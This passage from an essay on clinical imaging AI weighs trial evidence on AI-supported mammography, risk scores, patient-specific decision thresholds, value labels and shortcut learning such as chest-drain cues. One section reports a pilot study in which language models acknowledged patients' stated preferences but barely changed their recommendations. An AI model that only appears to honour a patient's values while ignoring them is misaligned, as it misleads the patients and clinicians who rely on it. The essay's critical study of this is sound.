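| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

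Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both present it as a 12% reduction. That was the observed difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support wasn't more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

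The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, the AI group had 420 and the standard group had 355. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so most of the extra 65 were probably cancers that standard reading would have left undetected for at least two years. Some would have been found at a later screen, when they were larger and harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which gives some grounds for optimism. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

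The trial compared what happened to women under two ways of reading, much as a drug trial compares two drugs, and nobody in it needed to know which features Transpara used. Swedish regions have started to adopt the new way of reading. London asked for this kind of comparison, which is much better evidence than an AUROC.

However, the trial can't show how the AI would do alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, told ecancer that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". If the AI marked a harmless spot, a radiologist could dismiss it. The low number of false alarms may be largely due to that check, which relied on the radiologist's own concept of a suspicious finding. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and less experienced ones might have been worse at dismissing mistaken marks. The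 trial also tested scores, marks and the new division of labour together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

England has begun a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). AI will check scans alongside radiologists in this trial too, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*.

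### Scores that name no finding

Transpara's marks give a radiologist something to look at, but some newer programs give only a number. Mirai, which Adam Yala, Regina Barzilay and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from the four standard views of a mammogram. It can give a high score to a mammogram in which radiologists see nothing wrong, so there is no finding to agree on.

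Yala and colleagues tested Mirai on mammograms from about 62,000 women at seven hospitals in five countries. Its concordance index, which is close to an AUROC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Researchers who had built a rival model got much lower figures for Mirai, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.64 in three groups of women, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk*. They had an interest in the outcome, but the tests may also have measured different things. A model scores higher when the test includes tumours already growing at the time of the mammogram than when it is limited to cancers that develop years later.

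The US Food and Drug Administration authorised another such program, Clairity Breast, in 2025. At a radiology conference that year, researchers reported that 5.9% of the women it classed as high-risk developed breast cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% of those it classed as average-risk. For a woman deciding what to do, these percentages are more useful than an AUROC, which measures only how well a program ranks people.

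Risk scores suit the accuracy view unusually well. Someone testing a pneumothorax detector has to decide which films show a pneumothorax, and experts can disagree. Researchers can test Mirai's risk scores by checking who later develops cancer. Pathologists diagnose the cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, so the test doesn't depend on radiologists agreeing about the original mammogram.

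A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, has tested whether acting on a score helps. Its program, AISmartDensity, scored the mammograms of 59,810 women whose screening result was normal. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the program rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was eligible for an extra MRI scan and the other had ordinary screening only. The investigators followed them for 27 months and counted "early detection failures": interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without.

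That is a large difference, but it rests on few cases, roughly 3 women against 17 if the two groups were about equal in size. Nobody yet knows whether the earlier diagnoses save lives, and regulators haven't approved the program for clinical use.

The trial also compared MRI with no MRI only among women the program had already selected, so it didn't compare the program with other ways of selecting them. For that comparison, the investigators looked to an earlier trial that had offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. ESMO's *AI-based score as a selection tool for supplemental MRI after negative mammography* reports 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in ScreenTrustMRI's interim results, compared with 16.5 in the earlier trial. The gap is big enough to suggest that the score selects better than breast density does, but the two trials studied different women in different countries.

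Suppose a woman with a normal mammogram and a high score asks whether she should have the MRI. Her doctor can tell her that offering a scan to 1,000 women like her would spare about 21 of them a late diagnosis. In the interim results, 38% of recalled women had cancer. With 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, that means about 168 recalls, and about 104 of those women would have further tests and turn out not to have cancer. She can weigh these numbers without knowing what the program detected in her mammogram, just as the man with the collapsed lung can weigh a needle against a drain.

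However, the reason for the score could change her decision in one respect. AuntMinnie reports that AISmartDensity has three parts, which assess the woman's underlying risk, how much her breast tissue might hide a tumour, and suspicious signs in the image. If her score is high because a tumour could be hidden, an MRI now clearly makes sense. If her long-term risk is high, one MRI wouldn't settle the matter, and she might also want to discuss preventive drugs or more frequent screening. The total score doesn't show which part was high, so she needs to be told that as well, though she doesn't need an account of every feature.

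### Choosing whom to test

The hardest objection to the accuracy view is that a test covers only the groups someone thought to examine. Choosing those groups seems to require knowing which features the model uses, but on the accuracy view we don't need to know that.

In an invented test set, 100 films show a pneumothorax, and 80 of them carry a marker printed by the emergency department. The model flags 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the 20 without a marker, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. The investigators then check its sensitivity separately by sex and by age. If markers are equally common in all these groups, sensitivity will be about 86% in each, and the model will look fair and reliable. Only a comparison of films with and without the marker would reveal that sensitivity falls from 95% to 50% when the marker is absent. The investigators would not make that comparison without some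 reason to suspect the marker.

Testing every possible group would not solve this problem. With just 20 yes-or-no facts about each film, there are 190 ways to pair them and 760 groups defined by two facts. If the model were equally good in all of them, a standard significance test would still flag about 38 by chance. Real differences would also be hard to detect because the groups would be small. Even in MASAI, a group making up 5% of the women in the AI arm would have had about four interval cancers, too few to support a useful conclusion. Some groups can't be tested at all because investigators didn't record the relevant facts. ecancer notes that MASAI collected no information on race or ethnicity, so its data can't show whether the results hold equally well across ethnic groups.

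Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the model should be tested at another hospital. A second hospital differs from the first in hundreds of ways, including many that nobody has thought about. If the second hospital prints no markers, the model's sensitivity there will be about 50%, and the staff will know not to use the model even if they don't know why it failed. Mirai's tests at seven hospitals served this purpose, and more varied sites are likely to expose more hidden weaknesses.

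This also happened outside imaging, with a program sold by the company Epic that predicts sepsis from medical records. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.63, when the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. They didn't need to know the program's inputs to detect the failure, because they could count who developed sepsis. Explaining the failure did take some knowledge of the inputs. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, adds that the program relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test.

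Testing a model at other hospitals is less likely to reveal a shortcut that works at all of them. Hospitals worldwide put chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung, so a model that responds to drains could pass at every one. Researchers have exposed this shortcut by testing films with and without drains separately, but they first had to suspect that drains mattered.

But the testers could have thought of drains without looking inside a model. London's rule is that a system should be tested on the decision it will support. Here a clinician wants help with a patient who hasn't been treated yet, so the test should use films of untreated patients. Applying the rule takes knowledge of how hospitals treat a collapsed lung, much as the pneumonia case took knowledge of what hospitals do for people with asthma. The objection is right that testers need background knowledge, but much of it concerns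 the disease and its treatment, and they can learn that without an explanation of the model.

Testing will still miss some shortcuts, because nobody can list everything that comes with a disease in every hospital. Looking inside the model can then suggest groups that the testers missed. When Yala and colleagues built Mirai, they identified a possible shortcut from the outside. They suspected that a model might respond to the make of the mammography machine, so they trained Mirai to make its internal features carry as little information about the machine as possible. An explanation used to find missed groups helps the people who design the tests, even if no clinician or patient ever sees it.

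The relevant figure for the 26-year-old man is how often the software is right about young people with a first collapsed lung and no drain. Its average accuracy over a hospital's whole archive could be much higher or lower. If nobody has tested the software on people like him, his clinician should give its output little weight and rely on her own reading of the film.

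## The view that patient values come first

Even if tests on similar patients have shown that the software's probabilities are accurate, someone must still decide how high a probability should be before the patient acts on it. Supporters of the third view think this threshold should depend on what the patient most wants to avoid. They argue that a developer who builds one threshold into the software for everyone has settled an ethical question and presented the answer as a medical fact.

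### The judgement inside a cut-off

Many imaging programs calculate a score but show the clinician only a verdict, such as whether to recall a woman after her mammogram. The developer has to choose the cut-off that turns the score into a verdict. A lower cut-off sends more healthy women for biopsies, and a higher one misses more cancers. Better data can help the developer estimate how many errors of each kind to expect, but not decide how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one cancer found early.

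The judgement can also enter through the training data. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram has to decide whether to recall the woman, so a model trained to reproduce those decisions learns how radiologists weigh missed cancers against false alarms, as well as how they spot tumours.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a simple equation involves such choices. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and guidelines told them until 2021 to adjust the result if the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race. Choosing accuracy as the only target was a value judgement, though the people who chose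 it probably didn't see it as one.

### Working out a threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. B is the benefit of acting if she has it, and H is the harm of acting if she doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so acting is worthwhile when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p ≥ H / (H + B)

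The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a version of it for treatment decisions in 1975. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to measure either on an absolute scale.

Two women can make opposite choices about a biopsy without disagreeing about anything in the image. Suppose software gives both the same 4% probability of cancer. The first thinks the benefit of a biopsy that finds a cancer is 49 times as great as the harm of one that finds nothing. Her threshold for accepting a biopsy is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, so she accepts. The second puts the ratio at 19, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so she declines. Among 100 women with this score, 4 have cancer and 96 don't. If each needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm, biopsies for all 100 would bring 96 units of harm, compared with 4 × 49 = 196 units of benefit by the first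 woman's weights and 4 × 19 = 76 by the second's.

A clinician could find the ratio by asking how many needless biopsies a woman would accept for each cancer found. Yu and colleagues describe more formal methods from decision analysis. In the *time trade-off*, a person says how many years in good health would be worth as much to her as a longer period in poor health. In the *standard gamble*, she chooses between living in poor health for certain and taking a gamble that would bring either normal health or death. The analyst changes the odds until she has no preference. These methods take time, and the answers can change with how the questions are worded.

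The formula can also be used in reverse to check tools with a fixed cut-off. If a program recommends recall only above 70%, anyone who follows it is treating the harm of a needless recall as more than twice the benefit of a useful one. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) gives the example of a 90% threshold for a patient who is averse to treatment, which implies a ratio of nine to one. A patient might weigh the harm that heavily for major surgery, but is unlikely to for a biopsy.

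Each action needs its own probability threshold. On an unclear chest film, a 30% probability of pneumothorax could be enough to justify a CT scan, which would probably confirm or rule it out but would expose the patient to some radiation. The same probability would be far too low to justify a chest tube. A program that reports "pneumothorax" whenever its score passes a single cutoff can't suit both decisions.

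### Six routes from a mammogram to a biopsy

In 2022, the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the imaging scientist Abhinav Jha used this reasoning to argue against fixed cut-offs in diagnostic AI. They compared six ways of deciding, after a screening mammogram, whether to do a biopsy or take no further action.

| Pathway | What the AI provides | What the clinician does | Patient's values considered? |
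|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Makes a recommendation that suits the patient's values | Yes |
| B | A recommendation that suits the patient's values | Accepts or overturns it | Yes |
| C | A probability | Makes a recommendation without knowing her values | No |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed cut-off | Accepts or overturns it | No |
| E | A decision from a fixed cut-off | Nothing | No |
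| F | A decision that suits the patient's values | Nothing | Yes |

Birch and his co-authors want more research on A and B and have concerns about the other four. Their objection to C is that it lets someone else decide how much uncertainty a woman should live with, not that it finds fewer cancers. The AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial was closest to C, and it found more cancers than standard reading.

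Under A and B, the clinic would learn a woman's values from a questionnaire at or before screening. It would be modelled on the form financial advisers use to assess an investor's risk tolerance. It would ask about false alarms, missed cancers, too much or too little treatment, and how much she values extra years in better or worse health. One proposed item asks whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one.

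The four also surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the image. Most disliked the idea that a radiologist or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them, or resolve it without considering their preferences. These answers give some support to A and B, but members of advocacy groups have probably thought more about medical decisions than most patients, and the published commentary gives no counts.

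The proposal comes with several cautions. The wording of the questions could sway the answers. A woman who usually hates false alarms may feel differently in a particular case, so she must be able to override her profile. Clinicians may not want the extra work. If the training data were few or unrepresentative, a single probability would look more exact than it is, and a range might be better. Some patients will have no preference or won't want to state one, so the software still needs a sensible default threshold. Somebody has to choose that default, so for those patients the software still contains a value judgement.

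### What a patient has to understand first

Birch and his co-authors also warn that many patients don't know about overdiagnosis, the discovery of a disease that would never have harmed them. These patients may be unable to weigh the risk of an unnecessary diagnosis against the risk of a missed cancer.

The threshold formula shows how much this can matter. The woman who put the ratio at 49 did so because she assumed that finding any cancer averts a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten of the cancers a biopsy would find are harmless, and that she would consider treatment for a harmless cancer 60 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The average benefit of finding a cancer drops from 49 units to 0.7 × 49 − 0.3 × 60 = 16.3. Her threshold rises from 2% to 5.8%, so she should now decline a biopsy at a probability of 4%. Her decision changes because she has learned what a diagnosis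 can lead to, though she still cares about the same things.

The view that concepts come first is partly right, because a patient can't state useful preferences about outcomes she misunderstands. But what she needs to understand is what can follow a diagnosis, and a clinician can explain that in a few minutes, even if the software and the radiologist don't agree on what a tumour looks like.

### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

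Value judgements are easier to see in software that recommends treatments. IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that this ranking put length of life first for every patient, when some would rather have comfort. She also feared that doctors and patients would treat the list as the correct answer and not notice the value judgement in it.

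A doctor can discuss the list with the patient, but McDougall thought this was too late, because the patient's values should drive the ranking rather than come up in response to it. She proposed "value-flexible" software, which would rank the options by each patient's goals. Existing work on ethical design mostly looks for values that a community shares, whereas she wanted software to accommodate differences in values.

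In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci made three objections. He first argued that Watson is machine learning and not AI, which has little bearing on whether its rankings contain values. He also argued that machine learning is unusually well placed to take account of individual preferences, certainly better placed than an overworked oncologist. McDougall could accept this, since she was asking developers to do that. His third and best objection was that Watson gives advice, while the doctor and patient still make the decision. He added that doctors have always been able to sway patients by how they present the options, so the problem isn't new.

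Di Nucci ended with a worry about McDougall's remedy of including the patient's wishes in the software's calculation. The software's advice would then no longer be purely medical, and the doctor might be unable to tell which parts were medical and which reflected the patient's wishes.

McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she was not predicting an apocalypse and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. The other side later drew a less sharp line between advice and decision as well. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela point out that Watson supports a decision by producing its own answer. Doctors could therefore give Watson anything from very little say to full control.

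They also examine the rates of agreement with oncologists that IBM used to promote Watson. Two early studies, in India and Thailand, found agreement of 76% to 98%, depending on the cancer and its stage. These studies counted a match if Watson had rated the oncologists' choice green or amber. In Thailand, some mismatches arose because local doctors preferred non-American guidelines for certain cancers. Even 98% agreement with oncologists wouldn't show that the treatment suited the patient.

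Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a better measure, *value-congruence*, borrowed from research on patient decision aids. It is the extent to which the option a patient ends up with matches what she says matters to her. This measure makes a philosophical dispute testable, and researchers already use it. In the meta-analysis *Clarifying Values*, methods that had patients score options against several criteria produced more congruent decisions than other methods did. Debrabander and Mertes also separate two ways Watson might affect autonomy. How it presents results could influence the way a patient decides, and how it produces its knowledge could affect her ability to carry out what she wants.

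For imaging, Di Nucci's closing worry is a reason to prefer pathway A to pathway B. If the software prints only "no recall", the radiologist can't tell whether that is because the mammogram looked normal or because the woman reported on her questionnaire that she dreads false alarms. If the software gives the probability and leaves the threshold to be discussed with the woman, the radiologist can question the probability and she can change her mind about the threshold.

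### Reasons the patient can check

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, think patients should also be able to understand why a recommendation fits their values. They describe a woman with advanced cancer who has months to live and wants to see her granddaughter born in six months. Software that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are) recommends palliative care. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy and can't explain the difference, but follows the software because it has a better record than unaided doctors.

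The software may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause more pain than she could bear, or that she would die before the birth anyway. Or it may have had no information about the birth. She might well accept either prediction as a reason, but not the missing information, and she can't tell which it was just from knowing what the software maximises. A doctor's assurance wouldn't be enough either. Even if he has known her for thirty years and is right about what she would want, he takes over her decision if all he tells her is to trust him.

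Muralidharan and colleagues argue that value-flexible software would help but wouldn't be enough. A questionnaire that captured everything relevant would be too long to use, and a short one would miss things like a grandchild's birth. Preferences also change, for instance when a patient who didn't want six more months of suffering learns that her daughter is pregnant.

They then argue that transparency provides the wrong kind of information, because it shows how software reached a recommendation when the patient needs to know whether the recommendation is right for him. Suppose software recommends palliative care to a man named Hal, and an accurate explanation shows that it relied heavily on the fact that he plays badminton. Hal might reject the advice as absurd. Yet palliative care may still suit him, because he loves food and chemotherapy would cause nausea and mouth sores while extending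 his life by only a few months.

Their alternative is a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. One model makes the recommendation, and a second, probably a language model, writes one or more arguments for it that state what a patient would have to value to accept it. The doctor checks the medical claims and the patient checks the values. The woman with cancer would read that six extra months aren't worth a moderate loss of quality of life. Even though this is wrong about her values, reading it would help her, because she could see that she disagrees, given the birth, and choose chemotherapy.

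The second model's reasons needn't be the ones the first model used. This seems acceptable for values, since Hal is the authority on whether he would rather enjoy his food. But it also means that the badminton-based recommendation adds nothing to the case for palliative care. Good reasons for palliative care would be equally good in a leaflet, and a fluent model could presumably write a decent case for chemotherapy too. Hal would be better served by the best argument for each option than by several arguments for the one the software happened to recommend.

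Reasons of this kind are more dangerous when they concern an image. A program by Zeynep Akata and colleagues inspired Justifiable AI. It explains why a bird in a photograph is, say, a western grebe by citing features of the bird, whether or not the classifier used them. Similar software might write that a chest film shows a lung edge with no markings beyond it. That sentence would fit any pneumothorax, so it can't help a clinician who doesn't see the edge herself. In a later paper with Lim, Savulescu and Schaefer reject such after-the-fact justifications. The two papers are compatible if patients need reasons to test against their own values, while clinicians need to know what the model responded to.

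Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the AI is reliable about the facts. They suspect that somebody is owed a justification even when software only establishes medical facts, but they leave open what that justification would have to contain.

### Labels for values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), by a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, proposes that clinical AI carry a label showing its priorities. The paper, announced in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, calls these labels "Values In the Model". In one of its examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. Software shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while software tuned by an insurer recommends physical therapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but neither the man nor his doctor can see the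 financial interest behind it.

The developer would supply part of the label by disclosing whether it had deliberately tuned the system towards, for example, more procedures. The rest would come from tests on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, so the label could show whether a system tends to side with most insurers and against most patients. The group would renew the library regularly, because published cases end up in the training data of new models.

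In one such case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses supplements, and the question is whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Of the clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also split. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also found that physicians and leading models were both sharply divided when forced to choose between two clinical actions, neither of which was better on all of autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm and justice. Because there is no medical consensus on such questions, a label can't show how far a system departs from it.

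Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, collected the first data for labels of this kind. He gave four language models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and added a patient's statement such as a preference for quality of life over length. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13 to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives 3 to 7%, which seems to come from dividing by the four-point range twice.)

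Basu interprets the small shifts as a form of misalignment. They may be, but nobody established how much the recommendations should have changed, and a patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever he prefers. The study was a pilot with one run per condition, and newer models have replaced those it tested. It is more useful as a warning that software may mention a patient's wishes without acting on them.

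These labels are mainly for systems that recommend care. An imaging tool that only flags a finding could have a much simpler label, listing its cut-off, its error rates at that cut-off, and the ratio of harm to benefit that the cut-off implies.

### When the probability is wrong for the patient

A patient's threshold must be compared with a probability, which may be wrong. Yu and colleagues note that a decision analysis is only as good as its list of outcomes, its measurement of what people value and its probabilities. If the software gives a probability of 4% and the real figure for women like the first patient is 1%, she will have a biopsy that she would refuse if she knew the real figure. The more closely her clinician follows her threshold, the more directly the software's error determines her care.

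An error in the estimated risk doesn't change the decision if the estimate stays on the same side of the patient's threshold. If the software says 40% and the truth is 20%, both women should still have the biopsy. Patients' values therefore help to show where accuracy matters, which is an advantage of starting with them. *Decision curve analysis* uses this idea to judge a model over a range of thresholds, without asking each patient for her own. Suppose 40 of 1,000 women have cancer. At a threshold of 2%, a tool flags 300 women, including 38 with cancer. Someone with that threshold gives 49 needless biopsies the same weight as one cancer found, so the tool's net benefit is 38 − 262/49, or about 32.7 cancers. Biopsies for all 1,000 would give 40 − 960/49, or about 20.4. At a threshold of 5%, the tool flags 150 women, including 34 with cancer, for a net benefit of 34 − 116/19, or about 27.9.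 Biopsies for everyone would now be worse than none. The tool is therefore worth using at both thresholds, since it does better than giving biopsies to everyone or to no one.

But this is still an average over the women in the test. Suppose that exactly 4% of the women who score 4% have cancer, so the tool is calibrated at that score. Half of them had their mammograms on one make of machine, and 1% of those women have cancer. The other half had theirs on another make, and 7% of them have cancer. The woman with the 2% threshold will have a biopsy she shouldn't have if she was scanned on the first make, and the woman with the 5% threshold will decline one she should have if she was scanned on the second. A shortcut can produce this kind of error because it raises or lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the disease.

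No probability of cancer is uniquely right for a patient, because she belongs to many groups with different cancer rates. But she can reasonably ask that the figure take account of relevant facts her clinicians could know, including the make of the machine. Asking her more carefully about her values won't reveal that the machine matters. Somebody has to find that out by examining the model or its errors.

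## Whether image classifiers use the evidence clinicians use

A radiologist discovered how much one model depended on chest drains by reviewing the X-rays the model got wrong. The drain is now the best-documented shortcut in medical imaging. It matters for the 26-year-old man because he has a collapsed lung and no drain.

### How a treatment becomes a sign of disease

Many chest X-ray models learned from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software assigned the disease labels from radiologists' reports. After clinicians insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), they take more films to see whether the lung is re-expanding. If the report on such a film still mentions a pneumothorax, the film keeps the label. The drain shows up as a pale tube, whereas the edge of the lung is a faint line. Because the tube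 predicts the label well, training strengthens features that respond to it.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on this collection. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the pneumothoraces the network had missed and noticed that many had no drain. He then marked which of the test films showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and the films it flagged were correct 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. Four in five of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients whom clinicians had already treated.

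The size of the pneumothorax could also explain the gap. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and a small one is harder for anybody to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't match the films for size, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the drain.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran a more direct test. They trained a standard network on films in which three-quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with one-quarter of those without. The network then ranked films showing a pneumothorax but no drain against films showing a drain but no pneumothorax. The AUROC was 0.23, which means that the film without the disease got the higher score in 77% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the drain and the disease went together, the AUROC was 0.995. Kina and Petersen chose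 the proportions themselves and had only 100 test films, so the result shows how heavily a network can come to rely on drains, but not how heavily any product does.

Among patients with a collapsed lung, those without a chest tube are the ones who still have to choose a treatment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned that a model in an emergency department might miss a collapsed lung because the patient had no chest tube.

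### What the shortcut can cost an untreated patient

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model detects 95% of pneumothoraces when there is a chest drain and 60% when there isn't, and that 60% of the pneumothorax cases in the developer's archive have drains. On that archive, its sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%, and its specificity is 90%.

An emergency doctor estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of a pneumothorax, and the software then detects none. The table shows the results for 1,000 such patients, first using the developer's sensitivity figure and then using the true figure for people without a chest drain.

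| | Using 81% sensitivity | Using 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, missed | 38 | 80 |
| No pneumothorax, correctly cleared | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of pneumothorax after a negative result | 38/758 = 5% | 80/800 = 10% |

The patient has said he would want a CT scan if the chance of a pneumothorax were above 7%. The threshold formula implies that he values a scan that finds a pneumothorax about 13 times as much as he minds an unnecessary one. The doctor tells him the chance is 5%, so he goes home without a scan. The chance is actually 10%, and he would have wanted the scan if he had known.

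The software might raise fewer false alarms in people without drains, but this would barely help him. With a specificity of 95%, the chance after a negative result would still be 80/840, or 9.5%.

If the developer had published the sensitivity for untreated patients, the doctor could have given the right advice even though the model was still responding to drains.

### What a model encodes and what it relies on

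Showing that a network can detect a drain doesn't show that its diagnosis depends on the drain. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it relies on in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. For example, a program that screens job applicants may encode an applicant's gender without using it to calculate the score. This distinction affects how much we can conclude from studies of shortcuts, which often blur it.

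Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from radiographs with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally can't do this. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses gave 0.61 at most, so neither explains the result. In most tests, predictions from one-ninth of the image were almost as accurate as predictions from the whole image.

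But Gichoya and colleagues had trained these networks to predict race. The result shows that films contain information about race and that a network can extract it, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. They still think there is an enormous risk, partly because a radiologist who checked the films couldn't see that anything was wrong.

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether networks could detect where an X-ray was taken and whether pneumonia models relied on that information. One network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays as coming from the NIH. This information could help a pneumonia model, because 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861. A pneumonia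 model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

To test whether the models relied on which hospital a film came from, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new films from those sites and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on films from those sites and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. This is good evidence that the models relied on the hospital, since only the link between hospital and disease had changed. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because that collection contained just 39 cases of pneumonia.

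Training rewarded early COVID-19 models even more strongly for recognising the source of a film. Developers took images of infected patients from journal articles and websites, and images of uninfected patients from the NIH, so any difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and found that the models lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain.

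Radiographers put a small marker on each film to show left or right, and the markers looked different in the two collections. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between one infected patient's film and one uninfected patient's film. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They used only one pair of films for this comparison, but it leaves little doubt that the marker affected the model's output.

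Few patients can have been harmed by these models. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Better image collections also remove some of the cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but the checks were for those two differences and could have missed others. Models that DeGrave and colleagues trained on a better-matched Spanish collection also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

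### A newer model and a smaller gap

Vision-language models learn from images and the text of reports together. Sourget and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* and found that all six did better on X-rays with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They froze the part of the model that processes images and attached 17 *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each predict the diagnosis from the output of one layer. Comparing the probes let them see where in the network a diagnosis becomes possible.

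On films from ChestX-ray14, the last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with a drain and 0.812 for patients without one. The gap was 0.028, compared with 0.17 in the older network, but this difference does not by itself show that the newer model had mostly stopped relying on drains.

The figures appear to compare films only within each group, those with drains and those without. If a drain adds the same amount to every score in a group, the ranking within that group doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. So a model could rely heavily on drains and show no gap in this test. Kina and Petersen avoided the problem by comparing films across the two groups.

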